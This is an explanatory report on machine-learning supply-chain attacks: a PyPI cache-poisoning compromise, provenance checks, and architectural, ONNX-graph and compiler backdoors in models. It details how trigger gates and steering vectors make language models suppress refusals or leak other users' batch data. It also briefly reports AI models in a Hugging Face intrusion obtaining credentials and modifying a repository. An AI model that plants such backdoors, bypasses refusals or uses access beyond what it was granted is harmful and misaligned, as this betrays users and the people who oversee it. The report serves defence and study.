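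The attackers used this access to tamper with the build cache, where build servers keep downloaded packages and other files so that the next build doesn't have to fetch them again. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) confirms that the attack targeted the project's GitHub build cache. The release workflow restored the poisoned files, packed malicious code into version 8.3.41 and uploaded it to PyPI with an attestation.

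Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that a malicious version of Ultralytics was uploaded to PyPI at 20:51 UTC on 4 December. It stayed there for about 12 hours, until 09:15 the next morning. Version 8.3.42, also malicious, followed at 12:47, again through the project's own workflow, and was available for an hour. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) found that people who installed these releases got XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

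The attestations for both versions were accurate because the files came from Ultralytics' repository and its usual workflow. But the workflow had combined the source with files from a poisoned cache, and the attestations recorded the workflow's identity, not everything the build had read.

Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, an engineering director at Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's system, replied that the compromised packages had valid attestations, according to Socket. He blamed weak security in the project's build process. The evidence supports Woodruff, because the project's workflow would sign the attackers' package, so they did not need to forge or avoid a signature.

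The records still helped investigators. Before anyone had found the poisoned cache, the attestations and Sigstore's public log showed that the first two releases had come from the workflow, not a stolen upload token, so PyPI staff and outside researchers could limit their search to the source repository and the build. The attackers had deleted their branches and files by then, but GitGuardian had kept copies because it scans public GitHub activity for leaked passwords.

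The attackers returned about 36 hours after the second release was taken down. At 01:41 UTC on 7 December they uploaded version 8.3.45, and later 8.3.46, directly to PyPI, using an old upload token that was still available to the project's workflow. PyPI suggests that the token dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing and had never been revoked. Neither release had attestations or matched any activity in the source repository, so investigators quickly saw that the attackers had changed their method.

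Schulz and colleagues attribute all four releases to the compromised workflow. PyPI's account is more convincing because it is based on the upload records and explains why only the first two versions had attestations.

Requiring an attestation from Ultralytics' usual workflow would have blocked versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but not 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Projects can close the easier route, uploading with an old token, by deleting such tokens when they adopt trusted publishing. PyPI has proposed helping with this, since a token that is unused while releases continue is probably no longer needed.

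### What a build level guarantees

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how much a build record can be trusted. At level 1, a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so the record is harder for the package's developer to falsify. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys away from the commands a build runs. The levels describe how a package was built, so malicious source code can go through a level 3 build and receive a genuine record.

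A shared cache undermines the isolation that level 3 requires. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), published seven months before the Ultralytics attack, describes an experiment on Angular, a framework for building websites. The researcher poisoned the cache of Angular's GitHub repository and showed that this could give access to the keys for updating Angular's website. An attacker could do the same to a level 3 build, which would still produce signed provenance for the altered package.

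Strictly, a build open to this attack doesn't meet level 3, because the SLSA specification forbids one build from planting false entries in another's cache. But users see only the finished record, which may not show that the build used a shared cache. The cache's history may not expose the attack either. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* describes a similar flaw in which the build system recorded that a valid file had entered the cache, but not which branch or build it came from. Release builds are safer without a shared cache, and PyPI advises publishers to avoid one.

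### Rebuilding from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Several people can then build the package on separate machines and compare hashes. If the Ultralytics 8.3.41 build had been reproducible, rebuilding it without the poisoned cache would have produced a different hash from the one on PyPI.

Matching hashes show that the published file corresponds to the source, but not that the source is safe. If everyone used the same malicious compiler, it would affect every build equally and the hashes would still match.

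Two builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons. Build tools may write the current time into an archive, store the files in a different order or include the build folder's name. Compiled code also varies with the compiler's version and settings. A framework such as PyTorch, which contains much compiled code for CPUs and GPUs, is therefore much harder to reproduce than a package written only in Python.

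For plain Python packages, a user can compare the published files with the source directly, without rebuilding anything. In this example, the folder `source` contains timm's public source code for version 1.0.20:

```sh
python -m pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all: -d wheel timm==1.0.20
unzip -q wheel/timm-*.whl -d unpacked
diff -r source/timm unpacked/timm
ls unpacked
```

None of these commands installs or imports timm. The third prints any differences between the Python files in the source and those in the package. Some differences are legitimate, such as a file that the build creates to record the version number, but new code in `__init__.py` that starts a background process would not be.

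The last command shows whether the wheel contains files outside the package's main folder. For timm, it should list only `timm` and a second folder of package information. The malicious startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was at the wheel's top level, so comparing only the main folders would have missed it.

This method works against attackers who change a package but leave the public source clean, as happened with Lightning and in both attacks on LiteLLM. But the user has to start from the genuine repository. A comparison with the copycat repository from LiteLLM's October attack might have found no differences.

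### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, usually with their versions, suppliers and hashes. SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats, and recent versions of both can also describe models and datasets. One document can therefore list a model's weights, the library that loads them and the packages that library needs.

The list is most useful after a bad release, when an organisation can search its lists for the affected version instead of inspecting every machine. An organisation with a list for each training server could have found every installation of Lightning 2.6.2 in minutes. A signed list that includes hashes can also serve as a manifest. The list doesn't prove that any component is safe or that the list itself is complete.

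Tools often create these lists by examining the installed packages, so they miss anything that arrives later, such as custom model code that a load call downloads or a kernel that a configuration specifies, as in CVE-2026-4372. To include these files, the organisation has to load the model in a test environment and record which files appear.

Model signatures may eventually contain some of the same information. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers add details such as the sources of training data and the hardware used. A signature would show who made these claims, but users still could not confirm them from the model's files.

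### If the hub is compromised

Hugging Face's hub supplies the model, its list of files and the history of changes. The July 2026 intrusion at the company gave users a reason to keep some of the evidence they use to check models outside the hub.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications on the hub). The company also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, later reported that the models had obtained user credentials with write access and modified one private source repository, but that nobody had merged or released the change. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that someone can have the access to alter a release even if no release was altered.

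There is no sign that public models were altered. But most users had to rely on Hugging Face's own investigation, because they had nothing to compare their files with. On the day of the announcement, someone with a manifest from June could have checked every model they used.

Pinning a model to a commit protects less against a compromised hub than against a new owner of an old account name. Hugging Face's download library requests the files in a particular commit but doesn't recompute the commit's hash, so a compromised hub could send different files under the same commit. When a user clones a repository with Git and selects a commit, Git confirms that the files match the hash, and its extension for large files does the same for the weights. The user can then load the model from that local copy.

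A manifest made on first download removes the need to trust the hub for later downloads, but not for the first one. A publisher's signature removes that need for all downloads, including the first, provided the publisher signed the files on its own systems and the user already knew which identity to expect. Few models have such signatures yet, so a manifest stored away from the hub is the realistic choice for most users.

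### Which checks would have worked

The table assumes that the user set each check to block any file that failed it. "Until an upgrade" means that a hash recorded before the malicious release would have kept the user on the old version, but would not have protected them after they recorded the malicious release's hash. The signature column covers PyPI attestations for packages and publishers' signatures for models.

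| Case | Hash recorded earlier | Signature or attestation | Comparison with public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, 2022 | Stopped, until an upgrade | PyPI had no attestations yet | Revealed |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Stopped, until an upgrade | Missed, because the attestations were valid | Revealed |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Stopped, until an upgrade | Stopped, because there were no attestations | Revealed |
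| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | Stopped, until an upgrade | Stopped only if normal releases had attestations | Revealed, because GitHub had no matching release |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Stopped, until an upgrade | Missed, because the project had not adopted trusted publishing | Revealed |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Stopped, until an upgrade | Missed, because the project's own process signed it | Revealed |
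| Model under a re-registered account name | Stopped | Stopped if the original owner had signed the model | Revealed only if the original files were still available |
| Malicious configuration for CVE-2026-4372 | Missed, unless someone added it after approval | Missed if the publisher signed it | Missed |
| One changed byte in approved model code | Stopped | Stopped if the publisher had signed the model | Revealed |
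| Backdoor signed by the model's author | Missed | Missed | Missed, because the source contains it too |

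## How altered architecture code changes a model's behaviour

Hashes, signatures and rebuilds don't detect a backdoor that a model's author put in its code. Such code can give normal results until the input contains a trigger, a pattern known to the attacker.

### Detector, path and effect

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines an architectural backdoor as one that exists in a network's architecture definition and biases the network towards behaviour the attacker wants when a trigger is present. The paper gives the example of a camera system that reads number plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection uploads an altered model to a public library, and the developer of the camera system downloads it. The system then works normally, except that it reports the wrong number for any car with a particular sticker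 next to its plate.

This backdoor needs three parts. A detector reads the camera image and outputs 1 if the sticker is there and 0 if it isn't. A path carries that number past the learned layers to a later point in the model, because those layers would mix it with everything else in the image, and further training could change the mixture. The third part is code that uses the number to change the result, for example by multiplying it by a large disturbance and adding the product to the model's scores.

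When there is no sticker, the disturbance is multiplied by 0 and the scores don't change. The developer might test the system on thousands of photographs of ordinary cars and measure exactly the same accuracy as for the original model. A test can reveal the backdoor only if some of its inputs contain the trigger, and the tester doesn't know what the trigger is.

### A gate worked by hand

In a language model, the trigger can be a single token. The detector that Briglia and colleagues used compares the number of each token in the prompt with the number of the trigger token:

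T = max σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|))

Here z is a token in the prompt and τ is the trigger. The vertical bars mean the distance between the two numbers. The sigmoid function σ turns large positive numbers into almost 1 and large negative numbers into almost 0. T, the largest result for any token, controls whether the attack takes effect.

Suppose the trigger is token 2040 and the prompt contains tokens 412, 2041 and 2040.

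| Token | Distance from trigger | 100 × (0.5 − distance) | After the sigmoid |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 412 | 1,628 | −162,750 | 0 |
| 2041 | 1 | −50 | About 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 2040 | 0 | 50 | Almost exactly 1 |

The largest value is 1, so T is 1. Token numbers are whole numbers, so no other token can be closer to the trigger than token 2041, and even that token contributes practically nothing.

The gate controls a change to the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents each token between layers. SmolLM2 has 576 of these numbers per token, but this example uses three. If the hidden state is (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) and the attacker's vector is (2, 0, −1), adding them gives (2.4, −1.2, −0.3), and every later layer uses the new values.

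Without the third token, T would be about 2 × 10⁻²², and the code would add about 4 × 10⁻²² to the first number. Computers normally store such numbers to 16 significant digits at most, so the sum rounds back to 0.4 and the model gives the same answer as the original.

A plain `if` statement that checked for token 2040 would do the same job, but a reviewer would be more likely to notice it than the formula's subtraction, sigmoids and maximums, which appear throughout ordinary model code. The formula also contains no learned numbers, so training cannot change it.

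### The first architectural backdoor

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of building a backdoor into a model's architecture. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white checkerboard in the bottom left corner of an image.

"Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks" uses AlexNet, an image classifier, as its example. AlexNet's first layers learn to recognise visual features, a pooling step averages the results over small areas, and the last layers choose a label. The researchers replaced the pooling step with their own version and connected it directly to the original image. An attacker can't know what the learned layers will do to the checkerboard that triggers the backdoor, so the detector has to read the image before those layers process it.

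The first detector looked for a solid white square. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each pixel, the code raised e (about 2.718) to the power of the pixel's value, subtracted 1 and raised the result to the tenth power. This turned a white pixel into about 224, a mid-grey one into 0 and a black one into about 0.01. The code then replaced each number with the smallest in the surrounding three-by-three area, so a large number remained only where all nine pixels were white.

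Ordinary photographs also contain white patches, which could trigger a detector that looked only for white. The improved detector calculated two averages for each small area, one large if the area contained white pixels and the other large if it contained black pixels, and multiplied them. The product was large only where both colours appeared close together, as they do in a checkerboard.

The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared it with two attacks that change a model's weights. BadNets trains the model on doctored images so that it learns to respond to the trigger, while the Handcrafted attack directly edits a trained model's weights.

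| Model | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean model | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10 per cent is no better than random guessing. The architectural backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the trigger was absent, and a user without a clean copy to compare it with would be unlikely to notice the drop. These are the best results from 50 trained models for each attack, which is a reasonable way to measure the threat because an attacker could also train many models and publish the best one.

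BadNets worked as well as the architectural backdoor here, so changing the architecture offers no clear advantage if the victim uses the model exactly as the attacker supplied it.

### Why the backdoor survived retraining

Many users fine-tune a model, which means training its existing weights further on their own data. To test whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored German traffic-sign classifiers on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor kept working.

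The hardest test simulated a victim who keeps only the model's code. The researchers took backdoored CIFAR-10 models in which each attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, replaced all the weights with random numbers, and trained the models to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The two weight-based backdoors no longer had any effect, but with the architectural backdoor, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, about an eighth of its normal level. In the published example, the model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

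An architectural backdoor can survive retraining because it is in code that the victim keeps, whereas retraining replaces the weights that store a weight-based backdoor. Training can still defeat a poorly designed architectural backdoor. If its detector responds to ordinary training images, training adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting errors. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a network could learn a copy of the backdoor's function and subtract it.

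Researchers also used a program to search for backdoored architectures. Fine-tuning disabled the backdoors it found within a few passes through the data, except those with triggers that never occur in real images, such as a negative pixel value in data that is always positive. To survive fine-tuning reliably, a backdoor needs a detector that almost never responds by mistake and a path with no learned parameters that could cancel its signal.

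An architectural backdoor also works only while the victim keeps using the altered code. Someone who loads the same weights with a clean class from Transformers gets a model without the backdoor, if the weights fit that class. This is another reason to prefer the library's own implementation when there is one.

The 2022 experiments used small classifiers and images no larger than 48 by 48 pixels. The attack was also untargeted, so the attacker could cause a wrong answer but not choose which one. The later layers treated all the classes alike, and the attacker could not predict what weights the victim's training would produce, so the answer "Will Smith" was a chance result of that training.

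### Choosing the trigger and the answer

Langford and colleagues showed how to detect any trigger and force a particular answer. They built their detectors from logic gates, which combine yes-or-no values as the circuits in a processor do. One, the NAND gate, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1.

Their code makes a NAND gate by subtracting each input from 1, adding the results and taking the sign of the sum, which is 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number. The sum is 0 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate outputs 0 in that case and 1 in every other. Enough NAND gates can carry out any logical test, so an attacker can use them to look for any pattern of pixels or tokens. The researchers found 1,067 exact ways to make this gate from four ordinary operations, so a scanner that looked for one formula would miss most of them.

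They could also force the model to choose a particular class. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 2, 5 and 1, and the attacker wants the first class to win when the trigger is present:

1. The code subtracts the highest score from all three, which gives −3, 0 and −4. The second class still wins, and the differences between the scores haven't changed.
2. It takes the lowest score, −4, and subtracts 1 to get −5.
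3. It multiplies −5 by the detector's output and subtracts the product from the first class's score.

Without the trigger, the code subtracts 0 and the second class wins. With the trigger, the first score becomes −3 − (−5) = 2, and the first class wins. This happens whatever the original scores are, because these steps always give the first class a score of at least 1 and the others at most 0. Retraining the weights therefore can't prevent it.

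One study sorts architectural backdoors into 12 types by how they detect the trigger, what path the signal takes and whether the attacker can choose the answer. On CIFAR-10, all 12 succeeded every time and none reduced ordinary accuracy. Clean and backdoored models trained from the same random starting point had final weights that were identical bit for bit, so comparing the weights would not reveal the backdoor.

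Half of the designs needed nine or fewer extra lines of code in a minimal implementation. Running time increased by a median of 5.4 per cent, which a user could easily mistake for normal variation between machines. One design was impractical because it made the model more than a hundred times slower.

An attacker can add a backdoor to a model's code without training anything. Langford and colleagues did this to a ResNet18 image classifier with an accuracy of 92.96 per cent, leaving its weights unchanged. Accuracy stayed within 0.05 percentage points of the original with their more precise detectors, and fell by at most 2.2 points with the least precise. An attacker could therefore republish someone else's popular model with its original weights and altered code.

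### Steering larger models

Early architectural backdoors for language models were closer to sabotage than to control of the output. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a detector that looks for one to three trigger words and changes the amount of random noise the code adds inside the model. Noise can make an answer worse but gives the attacker little control over what the model outputs instead.

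Briglia and colleagues used a steering vector to get that control in vision-language models, which process both images and text. To make a model refuse harmless requests, they ran it on 32 prompts that it refused and 32 that it answered. They averaged the hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a vector that pushes the model towards refusal, and the gate adds it when the trigger appears.

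When the trigger was present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every request in two sets of questions about images, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7 per cent in one set and 99.8 per cent in the other. Accuracy on questions without the trigger did not change.

Another vector made both models call harmful images harmless every time, which would help someone get banned pictures past a moderation system. A third made them identify other makes of car as BMWs. In the image generator FLUX.1, a vector for nudity raised the share of images that an automated judge classified as nude from 0.8 to 90.5 per cent, although the captions were innocent. The same attack on the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 reached only 19.3 per cent.

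The high success rates don't measure how well a backdoor would escape notice. In the refusal tests, the trigger was the word "image", which people often use when asking about pictures. A real backdoor with that trigger would cause so many refusals that users would soon complain. The image-generation tests used a less noticeable trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o".

Steering can also make the model worse at its normal task while the trigger is active. In an image-search test, the attack raised the share of top results that showed women from 15.2 to 65.1 per cent, but the share of searches that put the correct image first fell from 34.8 to 11.7 per cent. An attentive user might therefore notice that something was wrong.

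Briglia and colleagues stored the steering vector in the same file as the model's weights. Anyone with a hash of the original file could tell that it had changed, even though the learned weights had not. An attacker could write the vector into the Python code instead, but thousands of unexplained numbers in a source file would look odd.

The researchers loaded one of their backdoored models from a private Hugging Face repository with the trust flag on. They also described how an attacker could offer the altered code on GitHub as a faster version of a popular model, for users to install with pip. This puts the altered classes among the user's Python packages, so a program can load them without custom model code from the hub.

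### Backdoors in stored graphs

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model stored as a graph, which contains no Python code. ONNX is an open format for such graphs, and people often convert finished models to it to run them on different systems. A user who refuses custom Python for safety may still accept a graph from a stranger.

HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a way to add a backdoor directly to such a graph. In *ShadowLogic* (2025), Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring applied it to two language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. Their trigger phrase switched on a vector that suppressed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with Phi-3 and 70 per cent with Llama, compared with 0 per cent for the unaltered models. It increased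 response time by about 1.2 per cent.

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and after the first step the new input may no longer include the user's prompt. A detector that read only the input would then miss the trigger. Schulz and colleagues solved this with the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. When the trigger first appears, the graph writes a random marker into the cache and replaces the trigger with blank space. It then checks for the marker at each later step.

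The paper is inconsistent about how well the backdoor is hidden. Its introduction describes disguising the condition as a matrix multiplication, but the backdoor in its methods section uses ONNX's explicit `If` operation, which is easier to find in a graph.

Someone who has the model on their own computer can usually suppress its refusals without a backdoor. The attack matters more when a company offers the model to the public and relies on those refusals to prevent misuse. The attacker could send the trigger phrase and get answers that the model refuses to give other users.

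HiddenLayer's announcement claimed that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledged a year later that they had not tested this on language models. They cited evidence from a much smaller model. For *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), Ring and Divyanshu asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to the code of an image classifier that detects people. The altered model always reported that nobody was there when the image had a red square in the corner. The attack still worked every time after the model was converted to ONNX and to NVIDIA's TensorRT format, and fine-tuning on clean images did not weaken it.

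For comparison, Ring and Divyanshu trained the original classifier on mislabelled images to put a similar backdoor in its weights. That backdoor worked on 73.82 per cent of images with the red square, and fine-tuning on clean data cut the figure to 35.68 per cent. The original model already gave the wrong answer on 36.16 per cent of such images, so fine-tuning had removed the backdoor completely, although Ring and Divyanshu describe it as more than halving the backdoor's effectiveness. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for graph backdoors and so has an interest in showing that they persist, but the result agrees with what Bober-Irizar and colleagues found.

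### Leaks between users in the same batch

A company that runs a model for many people usually collects several requests into a batch and runs the model once on the whole batch, because this makes better use of the GPU. The server then sends each user their own result. In a correctly designed model, one user's request has no effect on another's answer.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed that a backdoor could break the separation between users whose prompts are processed in the same batch. They added a detector to the ONNX graph of Gemma-2B, a Google language model. The attacker starts a prompt with a trigger such as `@@get`. The detector adds up part of the model's cache and compares the total with the value that the trigger would produce. If the two match, the graph copies data between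 different users' places in the batch.

Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a diagnosis, and the attacker's request is in the same batch. In a Get attack, the patient and the attacker both receive the patient's answer, and the patient has no reason to suspect anything. In a Set attack, the patient receives an answer that the model generated for the attacker's prompt, which could contain false medical advice or a link to a fraudulent site.

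These two attacks work every time the trigger activates, because the graph copies numbers from one place to another. Neither gives the attacker the patient's original question. For that, Küchler and colleagues proposed a third attack, called Steer, which changes the victim's hidden state so that the model repeats the question before answering it. In their tests, with the best choice of layer, steering made Gemma repeat the question 93 per cent of the time, Apertus 99 per cent and Qwen2-VL 100 per cent. The unaltered models repeated it 5 to 8 per cent of the time.

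Steering was much less effective at some other layers, in one case working only 7 per cent of the time. This offers little protection, because an attacker can test every layer before releasing the model. The researchers also used steering to make models refuse requests or threaten to report the user to a security team.

The attacker normally can't choose who else is in the batch, so spying on a particular person would be difficult. Collecting answers from strangers or sending them fraudulent links would be easier.

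Some models leak information between users by accident. Küchler and colleagues found such leaks in 269 of the 1,680 ONNX files they examined from Hugging Face. The cause was dynamic quantisation, which saves memory and time by converting numbers to a small range of integers while the model runs. The operation based the conversion on the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so an unusually large value in one request could change how numbers in the other requests were rounded. These leaks would probably be difficult to exploit. Since they can happen by accident, a leak between users does not prove that someone planted a backdoor.

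The researchers proved that another 361 files kept users separate, but only for the input size they tested, so the files could still contain a backdoor that activates at a different size.

### How realistic the attack is

An attacker has to get altered code or an altered graph onto the victim's system, and later get the trigger into an input. The attacker can do the first by publishing a model or a modified package, or by tampering with a compiler so that it adds the backdoor when it converts a model. Küchler and colleagues think code review at the largest AI companies may deter a dishonest employee, and they see the main risk as outsiders who convert or fine-tune popular models and share the results.

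An attacker needs little money or equipment. Bober-Irizar and colleagues ran all their experiments in less than seven days on a single graphics card, and adding a backdoor to a trained model's code takes far less. Delivering the trigger may be harder. Anyone can send a phrase to a public chatbot or put a sticker on their own car, but it is much harder to reach a model that reads only a company's internal documents.

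Many attackers would find it easier to change the weights than the architecture code. Someone who publishes a model usually controls both. A backdoor in the weights leaves no suspicious code for a reviewer to find, and it still works if the user loads the model with a clean class and the trust flag off. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites theoretical work by Goldwasser and others on altered weights that no practical test can distinguish from clean ones.

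An architectural backdoor makes more sense if the victim is likely to retrain the model, or if the attacker controls only the code. The maintainer of a popular fork, for example, could affect models whose weights came from someone else.

If a victim has already agreed to run an attacker's Python, the code could steal passwords immediately, which is more direct than altering the model's arithmetic to change its answers. Changing the answers is more attractive if the victim runs the model on an isolated machine, or if the answers themselves are valuable, as in fraud detection or content moderation.

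In a July 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues found no public demonstration that anyone could trigger a suspected architectural backdoor in a model found outside research. The survey does report that Guardian, an automated scanner made by the security company Protect AI, had checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 problems.

That total doesn't show how many models had suspicious graphs. The survey's introduction implies that all the warnings were about structures like architectural backdoors, but a later passage describes them more generally as unsafe or suspicious findings. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists several other threats that Guardian scans for, including code that runs when a model loads.

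At least one publisher has disputed such a warning. In the Hugging Face discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about an alleged architectural backdoor in one of its models. Minish Lab replied that it believed the warning was a false positive and linked to the code it had used to create the file. A publisher's denial is not independent evidence, but others can check it using the code.

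Repositories from well-known companies can receive these warnings too. A scan on 27 July 2026 marked an NVIDIA repository as suspicious for the same reason, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. The entry doesn't identify a trigger or show that the model misbehaves. For such warnings, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* recommends examining the graph in a viewer such as Netron, or contacting the model's creator if that isn't possible.

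## Tampering with layer operations, compilers and training code

A graph viewer such as Netron shows a model's operations and the connections between them, but not the code that carries out each operation. That code comes from the framework or from a compiler that translates the model for a particular machine. An attacker who alters it can change the model's answers without changing the published weights or architecture definition. Altered training code can instead put a backdoor in the weights themselves, before anyone has computed a hash of them.

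### From a layer call to the processor

When SmolLM2 processes a prompt, each of its thirty layers calls an attention function in Python. The function passes tables of numbers to PyTorch, whose dispatcher checks which device holds them and what number format they use. The dispatcher then picks a matching kernel, such as one for 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA GPU. The processor runs that kernel's machine code, which is not in the layer's Python file.

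Many users compile a model to make it faster or to run it on a phone. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng et al., 2025) describes the compiler's two stages. The front end turns the model into a graph and simplifies it, often by fusing several operations into one so that the processor launches fewer kernels. The back end rewrites each operation for the target processor and generates machine code. Between the original Python and the machine code, the compiler works on a version of the model called an intermediate representation.

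Neither the weights file nor the architecture definition contains a kernel, so a user can hash both, find them unaltered and still run altered arithmetic. A manifest can reveal a replaced kernel only if it also covers the framework's compiled files, and a compiler may generate new machine code after the check. Childress and colleagues point out that no analysis of software can find tampering in the chip that runs the kernel.

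### A wrong number in attention

SmolLM2's attention heads are 64 numbers wide. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, multiplies each score by 1/√64, or 0.125, and converts the results into shares of attention that add up to 1. The multiplication keeps the scores from growing with the width of the head.

Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 16 and 8. Multiplying by 0.125 gives 2 and 1. The softmax function then raises e to each number and divides each result by their total, so the first token's share is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731. The second row shows the result if an altered kernel uses 0.120 instead.

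| Multiplier | Scaled scores | First token's share | Second token's share |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.125 | 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.120 | 1.92 and 0.96 | 0.723 | 0.277 |

The Python code in Transformers correctly calculates the multiplier from the width of the head, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it, but the altered kernel ignores the value it receives. Nothing crashes, the shares still add up to 1, and the model's text probably reads normally. SmolLM2 has nine heads in each of its thirty layers, so the error occurs in 270 places for every token. Whether it changes the next word depends on how close the leading candidates were. An attacker who wanted more than slightly different answers could have the kernel use the correct multiplier until a trigger appeared.

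### Rewriting the framework from another package

An attacker can change how PyTorch behaves without modifying its files on disk, so their hashes still match. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, shows how an unrelated package can replace parts of the framework while a program runs. Python packages in the same process share memory, and any of them can attach another package's function name to its own code. In the paper's simplest demonstration, importing a dependency changes PyTorch's value of π to 3.0 for the rest of the program. The custom Qwen2 class described earlier similarly replaced the library's own class in memory, though without malicious intent.

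A malicious dependency could replace a model's `forward` method or the softmax function in the same way. It could also weaken the steps around the model. In one of the paper's examples, a program shrinks images before classifying them. The developer chooses a method that averages all the pixels in each area, but the dependency substitutes one that keeps only one pixel from each. An attacker can then submit a picture that looks harmless at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk.

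In another example, the dependency steals the model's weights by hiding them in the lowest bit of each colour value in the images that the model generates. A 256-by-256 image has 196,608 such values, so it can carry about 24 kilobytes. At that rate, weights the size of SmolLM2's would take about 11,000 images. The attacker receives the data in ordinary responses to their requests, so a monitor that watches for unfamiliar connections would find none.

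These are proofs of concept, and Gao and colleagues report no success rates. The attacker also has to get code into one of the many packages that the program imports. The paper counts 305 direct and indirect dependencies for Transformers, compared with 14 for requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. The 305 appear to include packages that only Transformers developers need, so an ordinary installation has fewer. Removing dependencies would leave attackers fewer packages to target, but PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to drop optional ones because they saw too little benefit.

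A program can't reliably check whether a dependency has replaced another package's functions, because the same dependency could also replace the function that does the checking. A separate process could inspect the program's memory, but Gao and colleagues consider that too complicated. They recommend searching the source of every dependency for code that assigns new values to another package's functions. Ordinary packages seldom do this, so any match is worth examining closely. The search will miss a package that makes the change in compiled code and doesn't publish the source.

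### A compiler that adds a backdoor

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a backdoor to any model it compiled. The original model was clean, but the compiled program contained a detector and a switch that replaced the model's answer with the attacker's.

For text, the trigger was a pattern of gaps between repetitions of the same token. In one example, a message threatened to blow up buses and train stations, with the word "and" recurring at the chosen intervals, and the compiled classifier did not flag it as harmful. The same compiled model also responded to blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces, at the same intervals. For images, the trigger was a 10-by-10 patch in which some colour values differed from the rest by a single step.

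Every triggered input produced the attacker's answer. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change, and the effect on speed was negligible.

How well such a backdoor withstands testing depends on how many patterns a tester would have to try. The image trigger involves 300 yes-or-no choices, one for each pixel in each of three colours, so nobody could try every combination. The text trigger is much weaker, because its seven gaps, each one to nine tokens long, allow only 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. Ordinary testing would miss the chosen pattern, which does not occur in Wikipedia. But a tester who suspected this type of trigger and guessed the number of gaps could try every pattern in 80 minutes by running a small classifier on a thousand messages a second. The paper's claim that both triggers are undetectable from the model's outputs is therefore convincing only for the image trigger.

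Examining the compiled program is difficult too. Clifford and colleagues opened an infected copy of BERT, a Google text model, in Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The program's top-level structure matched that of a clean copy. The difference was further down, in a 12,000-line function that was about 600 lines longer than in the clean copy and called three extra functions. The names of the extra functions hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names. If builds are reproducible, someone with a trusted compiler could rebuild the model and compare the two programs.

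The easiest way for an attacker to reach a victim is to publish a model that is already compiled. An attacker could also distribute a prebuilt compiler, run an online compilation service, or contribute code to an open-source compiler, perhaps as part of support for a new chip. The last route depends on reviewers missing the extra logic. Automated checkers would be unlikely to catch it, since the code contains no memory error or other ordinary bug.

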